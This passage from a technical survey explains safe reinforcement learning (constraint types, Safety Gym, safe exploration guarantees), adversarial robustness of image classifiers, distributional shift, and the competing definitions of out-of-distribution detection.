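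The right constraint depends on what the cost represents. If it represents tyre wear, the warehouse owner can reasonably treat A and B as equivalent and budget for either, but if a cost of 1 is a scuffed box and 1,000 is a crushed worker, the equal averages don't justify choosing B.

Policy B's cost is also harder to estimate. A's cost shows up in the first episode, but under B there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that nothing goes wrong in a batch of 100 episodes. A Lagrangian learner would then estimate B's cost as zero and lower the multiplier.

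Other constraints apply to single steps or states instead of whole episodes. Suppose no step may cost more than 0.1. Policy A satisfies this constraint if it spreads its cost evenly over 100 steps, but violates it if the whole cost falls on one step. If failure states cost 1, all other states cost 0, and the cost must be 0 at every step with probability 1, then the learner must have zero probability of ever entering a failure state. This is the safety property used in formal methods, except that the formal property also rules out failures that have probability zero.

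Chance constraints are difficult to optimise directly, so a common substitute, described by Wachi and colleagues, is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is never greater than this expected number, so a limit of 0.01 keeps that probability to at most 1%. The limit can be stricter than necessary. A robot that gets stuck in an unsafe area for 100 steps once in 1,000 episodes has an unsafe step in only 0.1% of episodes, but it averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, ten times the limit.

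### Staying safe while learning

Each of these constraints could apply only to the finished policy or to every policy the learner runs during training. Most of this literature uses "safe exploration" to mean the second, which is much harder to achieve. Without prior knowledge, no method can guarantee zero violations during training.

Suppose a robot faces two unlabelled buttons. In one world, the left button starts a conveyor belt and the right one drops a shelf on somebody. In another, the buttons are swapped. Before the first press, the robot has had the same experience in both worlds, so if it presses a button, it presses left with the same probability p in both. The chance of dropping the shelf is then 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so it is at least one half in one of them. The robot could press neither button, but to know that this is safe, it would need to know already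 that waiting does no harm.

García and Fernández reach the same conclusion for high-risk environments. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls safety "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge. Methods for safe exploration therefore differ mainly in what they assume the learner, or someone watching it, already knows.

One approach assumes enough knowledge of the environment to tell which actions are reversible. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) includes it among five definitions of "safe" and credits it to Moldovan and Abbeel. An agent is safe if it meets an ergodicity requirement, meaning that it can get from any state it visits to any other, so that it can undo its errors. Ray and colleagues object that this rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. For example, a warehouse robot should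 be able to hand a parcel to a courier even though it can't get the parcel back. The definition can also be too lenient. If the state records only the robot's position, a robot that knocks someone over can count as safe because it can still drive back to its dock.

In teacher advice, the learner relies on someone else's knowledge. García and Fernández themselves developed one such method, in which the learner keeps a record of situations it has handled. When the current state is too far from everything in the record, the teacher chooses the action. García and Fernández later realized that the teacher might step in too late, so they changed the method to make the teacher more likely to take over as the distance grows.

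Gaussian-process methods assume instead that similar situations have similar costs. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the value at an untried point from the values at nearby points. It also gives an error band that is narrow near the data and wide far from it. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) use these bands to decide what a learner may try.

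Suppose the cost of each step must not exceed 0.5. An action with a predicted cost of 0.3 ± 0.1 is allowed, because the top of its uncertainty band is 0.4. An action at 0.3 ± 0.3 is forbidden, because its cost could be as high as 0.6. Each allowed action produces a measurement that narrows the bands around it, and some forbidden actions then become allowed. If no action qualifies, the learner makes an emergency stop and starts again from the beginning. It also receives a penalty for the move that led there, and the penalty is larger when the bands are narrow and the danger is more certain.

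The same scheme can enforce an almost-sure limit on a whole episode by limiting each step to what remains of the episode's budget. If the budget is 1 and the robot has used 0.7, the next step may use at most 0.3.

This method is a variant of shielding. A shield is a safety filter that often enforces a rule written in a formal language, so it needs a way to identify which actions would break the rule.

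In tests on small grid worlds and simulated robots, Wachi and Hashimoto's team found no violations, even during training. Their guarantee assumes that the error bands contain the true cost, which holds only with high probability, and that the emergency stop works from every state. Assuming a reliable emergency stop is reasonable in a laboratory with a person standing by, but less so for a Mars rover, one of the applications they use to argue that safety "on average" is not enough.

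### Safety Gym

Researchers tested early methods on different tasks and measured them in different ways, so it was hard to tell which worked best. Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built Safety Gym to provide a common test. It has three simulated robots: a point that moves on a plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each robot has three tasks: reach a goal, press the right button, or push a box to a target. Each pairing of robot and task has one version without dangers and two with them, which makes 18 environments with constraints. The dangers include forbidden zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

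Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues scored the final policy on reward and cost, as others had, but they also measured the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate includes harm the robot does before it has learned to act safely.

A learner can stay within a limit on expected cost and still commit many safety violations. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the limit was an expected cost of 25, a cost rate of 0.025. The point and car robots trained for ten million steps each, so a learner that exactly met the limit throughout would have had 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that learners that neither build a model nor store old experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

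The algorithm comparison reversed the 2017 result. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint, scores 1. TRPO is an older algorithm of the same kind.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
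| TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept most of the reward but also more than half of the excess cost. The Lagrangian methods came close to respecting the limit. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to its approximation errors, which seem to matter more in these harder environments. However, they left out the learned failure estimate that had given CPO a safety margin in most of the earlier experiments, tuned each type of algorithm by hand, and ran each one only three times per environment. Still, the results are evidence against CPO, and Achiam co-wrote both papers.

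The Lagrangian methods' low costs are less impressive on Doggo, where the PPO version earned a scaled reward of 0.000 and the TRPO version 0.054. Unconstrained PPO had learned to walk and do the tasks with the same robot, but under the constraint the robot mostly avoided danger without doing anything useful.

Achiam (2021) writes in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these results led him to return from CPO to the multiplier. The usual update adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and tends to swing back and forth, as in the warehouse table. Achiam and his collaborators added a term that responds to the present excess, which damped the swings, and another that responds to how fast the cost is rising, which could stop the cost from overshooting the limit.

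### Guarantees and robots in 2026

Safety Gym and its successors are still in use, and recent papers still compare new methods with CPO and the Lagrangian methods. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) object that researchers must choose between safety filters, which give strict guarantees but need prior knowledge, and CMDP methods, which learn the task and the constraint together but satisfy the constraint only on average.

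In their alternative, the learner estimates two values for each action, a task value, which is the expected future reward, and a safety value, which is based on the smallest margin from failure that the policy will have in future. The combined value is roughly the lower of the two, so an action that leads to failure gets a negative value however much reward it brings. A Lagrangian learner, by contrast, will accept some failure if the reward is high enough. Rao and colleagues prove, for problems with finitely many states, that the optimal policy stays safe at all times once learning has converged. With neural networks on simulated continuous tasks, they report near-zero violations at test time. The guarantee does not cover the period before convergence, because the learner has to learn the safety value from experience.

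Vignola and colleagues address that period. How the machine will respond to actions is unknown at first, so their method draws many possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process. It considers only policies whose expected cost stays under a slightly tightened limit in every version. As data come in, the method discards the versions that don't fit, and more policies qualify. Each policy must also visit states where the dynamics are still uncertain. Exploration ends when no safe policy can do so.

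They prove that, with high probability, every policy the learner runs stays within the limit. The proof requires a prior model with a known error bound and at least one policy that is safe under all the dynamics the prior allows. Even then, the learner may miss the best safe policy if it can reach that policy only through unsafe ones. The limit also applies to expected cost, so Policy B would count as safe in every training episode, including the one in which its cost is 1,000.

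In simulation, the learner had to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The method respected the limit throughout, while a version that checked only the average prediction of the dynamics broke it on both tasks. A real remote-controlled race car then learned to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres, with the cost defined as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car started from recordings of earlier drives, earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs. This is direct evidence that a real machine can learn within a limit, but it comes from three runs. The car also used an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process, so the theorem does not cover it.

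*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to chance constraints, which might require a drone to have at least a given probability of completing an episode without a collision. Each update moves the policy's weights in a direction as close as possible to the one that most improves reward, while meeting a condition that tightens as the policy nears the limit, as a control barrier function's does. If the first policy is safe, with high probability no later policy breaks the limit by more than an amount that depends on the errors in the learner's estimates.

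The method was used to train policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. While walking, the humanoid had to keep its body at least 0.67 metres off the ground and within set tilt angles. While crawling, it had to keep its body and head below 0.2 metres. On a squatting task, the method beat CPO on both safety and performance, and was safer than PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier while performing about as well. PPO with a fixed penalty did equally well when the penalty was right, but the right value varied widely between tasks.

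All of this training took place in simulation. The policies then ran on the real robots without further learning, and the drone avoided obstacles that flew towards it. The hardware runs therefore show that the trained policies transferred, but they did not test safe exploration, since only simulated robots fell or crashed during learning.

The experiments also departed from the theory. A direct chance constraint tended to stall learning, so Mestres and colleagues used a smoothed cost per step, which implies the chance constraint up to a small error. They acknowledge that the step sizes and the number of episodes per update did not meet the theorem's conditions. For a network with 100,000 weights, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a one-in-100,000 chance of error per update, their formula requires nearly 500 million episodes for every update.

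## Robustness to attack and to distributional shift

Most of the methods described so far assume that the machine's state is known. A robot that finds people with a camera has to infer that state from images, and a safety filter won't stop it for a person whom its image classifier has labelled as a box. Researchers call a classifier robust if it still classifies correctly when its inputs change. The word has two senses, because the change may be the worst one an attacker could find or one that occurs when the system moves to new surroundings.

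Adversarial robustness is about the worst case. A classifier f is robust at an image x with correct label y if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S

where δ is a change to the image and S is the set of changes open to the attacker. The proof that a car can brake in time under any disturbance within known bounds has the same form. Robustness to distributional shift is about an average. Researchers measure it as the share of correct answers on data from a new source, such as another hospital or the same road in snow, where nobody picked the images to cause errors.

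### Why tiny changes can flip an answer

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Most research considers images with changes too small for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how such changes can make a linear classifier err. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results.

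Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and answers "person" if the total score is above zero and "box" otherwise. A photograph of a person scores 0.8. An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.01 lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. The score is now −0.2, so the classifier answers "box". With ten times as many inputs, changes a tenth of the size would lower the score by the same amount.

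Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. They would typically move the score by about 0.03 (√1,000 × 0.001), so a tester who added random noise would conclude the classifier was very stable.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates which direction of change in each input value would increase the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, and moves every value by ε in that direction. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of images. Training on such attacks cut the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more.

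The attack is effective, but linearity does not fully explain it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether real networks behave linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and found that they do not. They were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear classifiers but only suggestive for deep networks.

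### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example's loss with the worst loss the attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training alternates between the inner maximum, which is the attack, and the outer minimum, which is the defence. For each training image, it uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for a damaging change. PGD takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, and after each step it moves the image back into the allowed set if it has left. Adversarial training then updates the weights so that the network does better on the altered image.

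If the loss were small for every allowed change, no allowed attack could succeed. But PGD finds a bad change, not necessarily the worst one. Mądry's team started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the resulting losses were all similar. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Under the team's strongest attacks, the trained networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

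### Defences that failed

Many other defences seemed to do better until researchers attacked them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they hid the information a gradient-based attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel, but did not remove the adversarial examples.

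Some defences clean up each image with a step that has no usable gradient, which blocks the standard attack, then pass the result to an ordinary classifier. Since cleaning hardly alters the image, the attacker can run the defence as normal but calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. If the defence instead alters its input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues fully defeated six of the seven defences that hid gradients and partly defeated the other, reducing four of the seven to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training by Mądry's team, one of the two defences that didn't hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

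Researchers therefore began to design a new attack for each defence, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen published defences whose creators had tried such tailored attacks. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a later defence from a top computer security conference. The defended classifier had 92% accuracy on ordinary images, and when he ran the creators' own attack on a sample, accuracy rose to 100%. The attack was evidently moving in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

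RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the leaderboard's 186 entries, the newest of which dates from 2024. The leaderboard covers CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
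|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The best defences still fail on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker changes pixel values by about 3% of the brightness range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% accuracy under attack, and reaching that level would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips then in use.

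Part of the gap between a score of 75% and a perfect score comes from invalid test images. When Bartoldson's team showed people the attacked images that had fooled the team's best network, some no longer looked like their original labels. The team estimates that roughly a tenth of the attacked images are invalid in this way, so people would score about 90%, still well above 75%.

### Certified robustness

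Even a strong attack can miss a change to the input that would fool the model, so some researchers try to prove that no allowed change will alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing provides such proofs for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best guarantee that the method can give with Gaussian noise.

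The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and asks the network to label them all. The most common label is the answer. A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so a label with a large majority must keep it. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has probability at least p_A, and every other label has probability at most p_B, the answer cannot change within a distance

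R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Suppose σ is 0.5. If 90% of the copies come out as "person" and 10% as "box", R is 0.64. At 99% and 1% it is 1.16. Like the guarantee of a safety filter, which holds for any controller, this one assumes nothing about what the network has learned.

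Robustness to larger changes requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and his co-authors report these results on ImageNet:

| Radius | Images with a correct and certified answer | Accuracy of the same classifier without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A certificate concerns only whether the answer will stay the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong. It also covers only one image, so each new image needs its own set of noisy copies. Because a finite number of copies can only estimate the probabilities, the certificate has a small chance of error, which the user can set in advance.

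The certified distances are also short. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change a single pixel from black to white, or 100 pixels by about a tenth of the range. A sticker that turns a black square of ten by ten pixels white is at a distance of 10, far beyond every radius in the table. Even the changes allowed on RobustBench can exceed the certified radii, since changing every value in a standard ImageNet input by 4/255 gives a distance of about 6.

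### How data can shift

Snow or a new hospital can change an image far more than these attacks do. In a distributional shift, the joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its correct label y differs between training and use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts such shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. This happens, for example, when a robot trained by day starts to work at night. The images are darker, but an image of a person should still be labeled "person", so a perfect classifier would remain perfect. A learned classifier may fail because it was trained on few dark images.

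In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90% of images with a person in them and 5% of images without. If half of all images contain a person, about 95% of alarms are correct. In a warehouse where only 1% of images contain a person, about 15% are correct, although the detector's error rates on each kind of image are the same.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relationship between input and label. If a warehouse starts sending blue totes to a different bay, the correct label for the same picture changes. Training the classifier on more pictures from before the change would not help, because their labels are out of date. A classifier could flag unfamiliar images for a person to check, but this would not reveal the new rule, because blue totes look the same as before. Several kinds of distributional shift can happen at once.

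### Whether scale and broader data help

Two benchmarks shaped much of the research on shift in images. ImageNet-C adds common corruptions, such as blur and compression artefacts, to ImageNet's test photographs. WILDS collects datasets with shifts that arise in practice. Its Camelyon17 dataset tests a tumour classifier on tissue from a hospital that contributed no training images, and its FMoW dataset tests a land-use classifier on satellite images from later years.

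ImageNet-C has lost much of its value as a test of shift. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that today's web-sourced training sets already contain most of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Recent models score close to the maximum, but this may only mean that they have seen blurred photographs before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its training data. Li and colleagues therefore built a test from six new kinds of distortion meant to be rare even on the web. The test was hard for current models, including Gemini and GPT-4o, but the best models still matched or beat the best human observers, whereas people used to do better than models on such tests.

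A larger model is not necessarily more robust. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), making ordinary classifiers larger had no effect on their performance on Camelyon17. On FMoW, only the first increase in size helped. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) laid text over images to test Qwen3-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, changed its answer on 25% of questions. The models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters changed their answers on 49%, 39% and 39%, although accuracy on the original images generally rose with size up to 8 billion. Some of those changes turned wrong answers into right ones, so the figures measure instability more than harm.

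Broader data has a better record of improving performance under distributional shift. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that radiology models first trained on a large and varied collection of scans did better under realistic clinical shifts than models trained from scratch, though they still did worse on shifted scans than on familiar ones. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) studied models that take labelled examples from a table as input and make predictions about it. More examples improved performance under shift on many tasks, sometimes up to about a million examples, but the gains differed greatly between models.

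A simple explanation for these results is that more varied training data make some unfamiliar inputs familiar. This helps a hospital that wants a scanner to work next year, but it gives less assurance about changes that nobody thought to include in the data. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for systems that act, since an agent can keep its skills in a new setting and use them for the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did.

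### Where the two kinds of robustness part

The linear classifier shows why resisting small attacks need not help with natural shift. If a photograph scores 2.0, changes of up to 0.01 per input cannot flip the answer, because they move the score by at most 1.0. But if half the weights are positive and dusk darkens the 500 inputs they apply to by 0.05 each, the score falls by 2.5 and the answer flips. The certificate is still correct, because it covers only changes of up to 0.01 per input.

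Experiments on real networks show the same limits. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested a digit classifier trained by Mądry's team, which nobody had yet broken under the attack rules it was designed for. They could fool it every time by changing only the background of each image, leaving the digit readable. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

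In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) paired adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to create pictures that the two classifiers in a pair labelled differently with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with a participant 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the images each agreed with people about half the time on the images made with their own pair, but this result is not very informative because a person's choice had to match exactly one classifier in the pair.

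Adversarial training can also make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel found that the robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary models of the same design. A robust model may therefore be less accurate even before the lighting or the hospital changes. Gilmer's and Reznik's experiments both used images that people had constructed, so the results don't rule out that adversarial training sometimes helps with natural shift, but they do show that it can't be assumed to.

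Coping with ordinary variation does not protect a model against an attacker. One robot policy, for example, largely withstood a random patch but not an optimised one.

### Safety, security and the stop sign

Mądry and colleagues motivate their work with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, and call the goal "security". For a car, security is also a matter of safety, because a misread sign can kill someone whether an attacker or the weather caused the error. A medical classifier that misses tumours at a new hospital can harm patients even though nobody has attacked it.

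Gilmer and colleagues object that the standard attack is a poor model of real threats. They looked for an actual product or service whose attacker would have to make changes that no human could detect, and found no convincing case. The usual example is a stop sign with a subtle pattern that makes a self-driving car misread it. Someone who wants cars to miss the sign can instead put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

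An attacker could submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench errs on about 21% of unaltered images, so this would take about five attempts on average. Gilmer's team infer that a defence that raises the error rate on unaltered images should count as making a system less secure.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2014 paper and this critique, dissents from that last point in the critique. An attacker benefits from errors that are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and a model with a low ordinary error rate can still make such errors. He proposes weighting accuracy on normal inputs and accuracy under attack by how often an attacker will be present. Suppose an ordinary classifier is right on 87% of normal images and none under attack, while a robust one is right on 79% of normal images and 62% under attack. The robust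 one is better overall only if attacks make up more than about 11% of inputs (8/70). For one real defence, the critique puts this threshold at 7.1%. Filters for spam or banned images might face attacks that often, but few stop signs do.

Carlini argues that attacks are worth studying even if nobody will carry them out, because if an adversary who is trying to cause an error cannot do so, chance will not cause it either. The argument holds for changes inside the set S, so an attack is a much more demanding test than random noise. But snow, dusk and a fallen sign are outside the sets that most of this research has used. Goodfellow and his 2014 co-authors intended small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would apply more widely. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions seem not to generalise even to other kinds of attack.

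## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: anomaly, novelty, open-set and out-of-distribution detection

A robust classifier still labels an input correctly when the input changes, but every label it can give is wrong for an object outside its categories, such as the dolly in the warehouse. Research on detecting such inputs goes by at least five names, and researchers disagree about which inputs each name covers.

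### Five names for related problems

The oldest name, outlier detection, comes from statistics. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, quote a 1969 definition of outliers as items that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They note that someone must still choose how to measure deviation and how much counts as marked. The choice of measure matters because two pictures can have similar pixels but show very different things.

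Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to fit all five tasks into one scheme. In their scheme, outlier detection examines a complete dataset, for instance to find wrongly labelled pictures. In the other tasks, the system is trained first and then judges new inputs. Anomaly detection defines what is normal, such as an undamaged part from one assembly line, and flags departures from it. A sensory anomaly belongs to the normal class but looks different, like a scratched part, while a semantic anomaly belongs to another class. Novelty detection has the same formal definition as semantic anomaly detection, but its users tend to see new things as worth learning from rather than as faults.

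In open-set recognition, the system must also sort the familiar inputs into their classes. Scheirer and colleagues formalised the task in 2013, focusing on open space, the part of the input space far from any training example. An ordinary classifier gives one of its known labels to every point there. Open-space risk grows with the amount of open space that gets a known label, and open-set methods try to keep this risk low.

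Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection grew out of a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel on how deep networks are overconfident when they classify kinds of input absent from their training data. For ordinary classification, Yang and colleagues consider it the same problem as open-set recognition, but researchers also use the newer term, OOD detection, for other tasks and a wider range of methods.

### How a detector scores an input

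A detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. If a cat-and-dog classifier produces logits of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the score is 0.98, and the detector accepts the picture as familiar.

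Only the difference between the logits matters here, so logits of 1 and −3 also give 0.98. The energy score keeps the information about their overall size:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The energy is −5.02 for the first pair of logits and −1.02 for the second. Lower energy indicates a familiar input, so a threshold between the two values would flag only the second picture.

Distance scores use features, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score finds the nearest class average μ_c and measures the distance to it in units of normal variation:

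s = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the list of features and Σ records how much they vary together in the training data. If the features vary independently, a feature 3 units from its average adds 9 to the score when its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 when its standard deviation is 10.

Density-based detectors use a generative model to estimate each input's probability density under the training distribution, and they flag inputs with low density. But models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, have given higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains why this should not have been surprising. If 1,000 numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero, about 10²¹⁷ times higher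 than at a typical sample. Yet almost every sample lies about 32 units from that point. A detector that flags low density would accept the all-zero input, although it looks nothing like the training data.

Even in one dimension, a density model that fits familiar inputs better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this with a small example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Random guessing achieves 0.5 and a perfect detector achieves 1. A density model correctly centred on 0 achieves 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left achieves 0.92, because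 its scores grow more suspicious as numbers get larger, and larger numbers are more likely to be unfamiliar. A detector needs the ratio between an input's density among unfamiliar inputs and its density among familiar ones, but the training data supply only the second.

### Where the surveys disagree

The main dispute is over which kind of shift a detector should flag. For a classifier trained on photographs, a sketch of a cat is a covariate shift, while an animal outside its list of classes is a semantic shift. According to Yang and colleagues, most OOD detection research targets only semantic shift, because a good classifier should recognise the sketch as a cat. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model may have to reject anything that departs from its training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes both conventions, one that counts only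 new classes as OOD and one that also counts changes of style or context.

Surveys also differ on how many known classes novelty detection may involve. Salehi and colleagues define it as open-set recognition with a single known class. Yang and colleagues allow many known classes, provided the system need not tell them apart. Yixuan Li co-wrote both surveys. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, use a third set of terms. If horses are normal, they call a zebra an anomaly, a rare small breed of horse an outlier and a new breed a novelty. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, the new breed would be a novelty only if each breed were a class of its own.

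Research areas differ on whether a detector may learn from known outliers. Outlier exposure, a popular way to train OOD detectors, trains the classifier to be unsure about everything in a second dataset. *AP-OOD* (2026), which works on text, describes using a large collection of web pages for this purpose. Yang and colleagues report that open-set researchers discourage extra data because they want guarantees about open space. In anomaly detection, Salehi and colleagues assume that the training data may contain unlabelled anomalies, which the method has to filter out. Hojjati and colleagues also allow labelled anomalies, as long as nobody assumes that these represent every kind that could occur.

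### A cat, a wolf and an X-ray

Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives a sketch of a cat, a photograph of a wolf and an X-ray of a human chest. The table shows what each definition requires. Its last row comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), which argues that a monitor should catch inputs the model gets wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar.

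| Definition | Sketch of a cat | Wolf | Human X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection, in a collection that is nearly all cat and dog photographs | flag | flag if it stands out enough | flag |
| Sensory anomaly detection | flag | not covered (new class) | not covered (new class) |
| Semantic anomaly or novelty detection | accept | flag | flag |
| Open-set recognition and most OOD detection | accept and answer "cat" | flag | flag |
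| OOD detection for high-risk uses | flag | flag | flag |
| Error detection | flag unless the model answers "cat" | flag | flag |

The definitions differ most clearly on the sketch. A detector that flags it raises a false alarm under the usual OOD definition but flags it correctly under the high-risk version.

The other two columns are less settled than they look. Many biologists class the dog as a subspecies of wolf, so whether a wolf belongs to a new class depends on what the classifier's owner means by "dog". *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) says the scope of "semantic shift" is still poorly defined. If the X-ray showed a cat, the usual OOD definition would require the classifier to answer "cat", although the X-ray looks even less like the training photographs than the sketch does.

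### What unstable terms cost

Open-set and OOD researchers test detectors differently, though Yang and colleagues regard the two problems as one. An open-set test typically splits a single dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown. An OOD test treats one whole dataset as familiar and others as unfamiliar, such as CIFAR-10 against images of house numbers. Scores from the two tests are not comparable, because a detector can do well on an OOD test by using differences in style between datasets, which an open-set test removes. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* finds that some benchmarks are trivial and that others contain OOD images that are practically undetectable.

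Some test sets label familiar objects as unfamiliar. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) examined datasets commonly used as OOD tests for ImageNet classifiers. In some of them, more than half of the images contained objects from ImageNet's own classes, so a detector that correctly accepted these images received a lower score.

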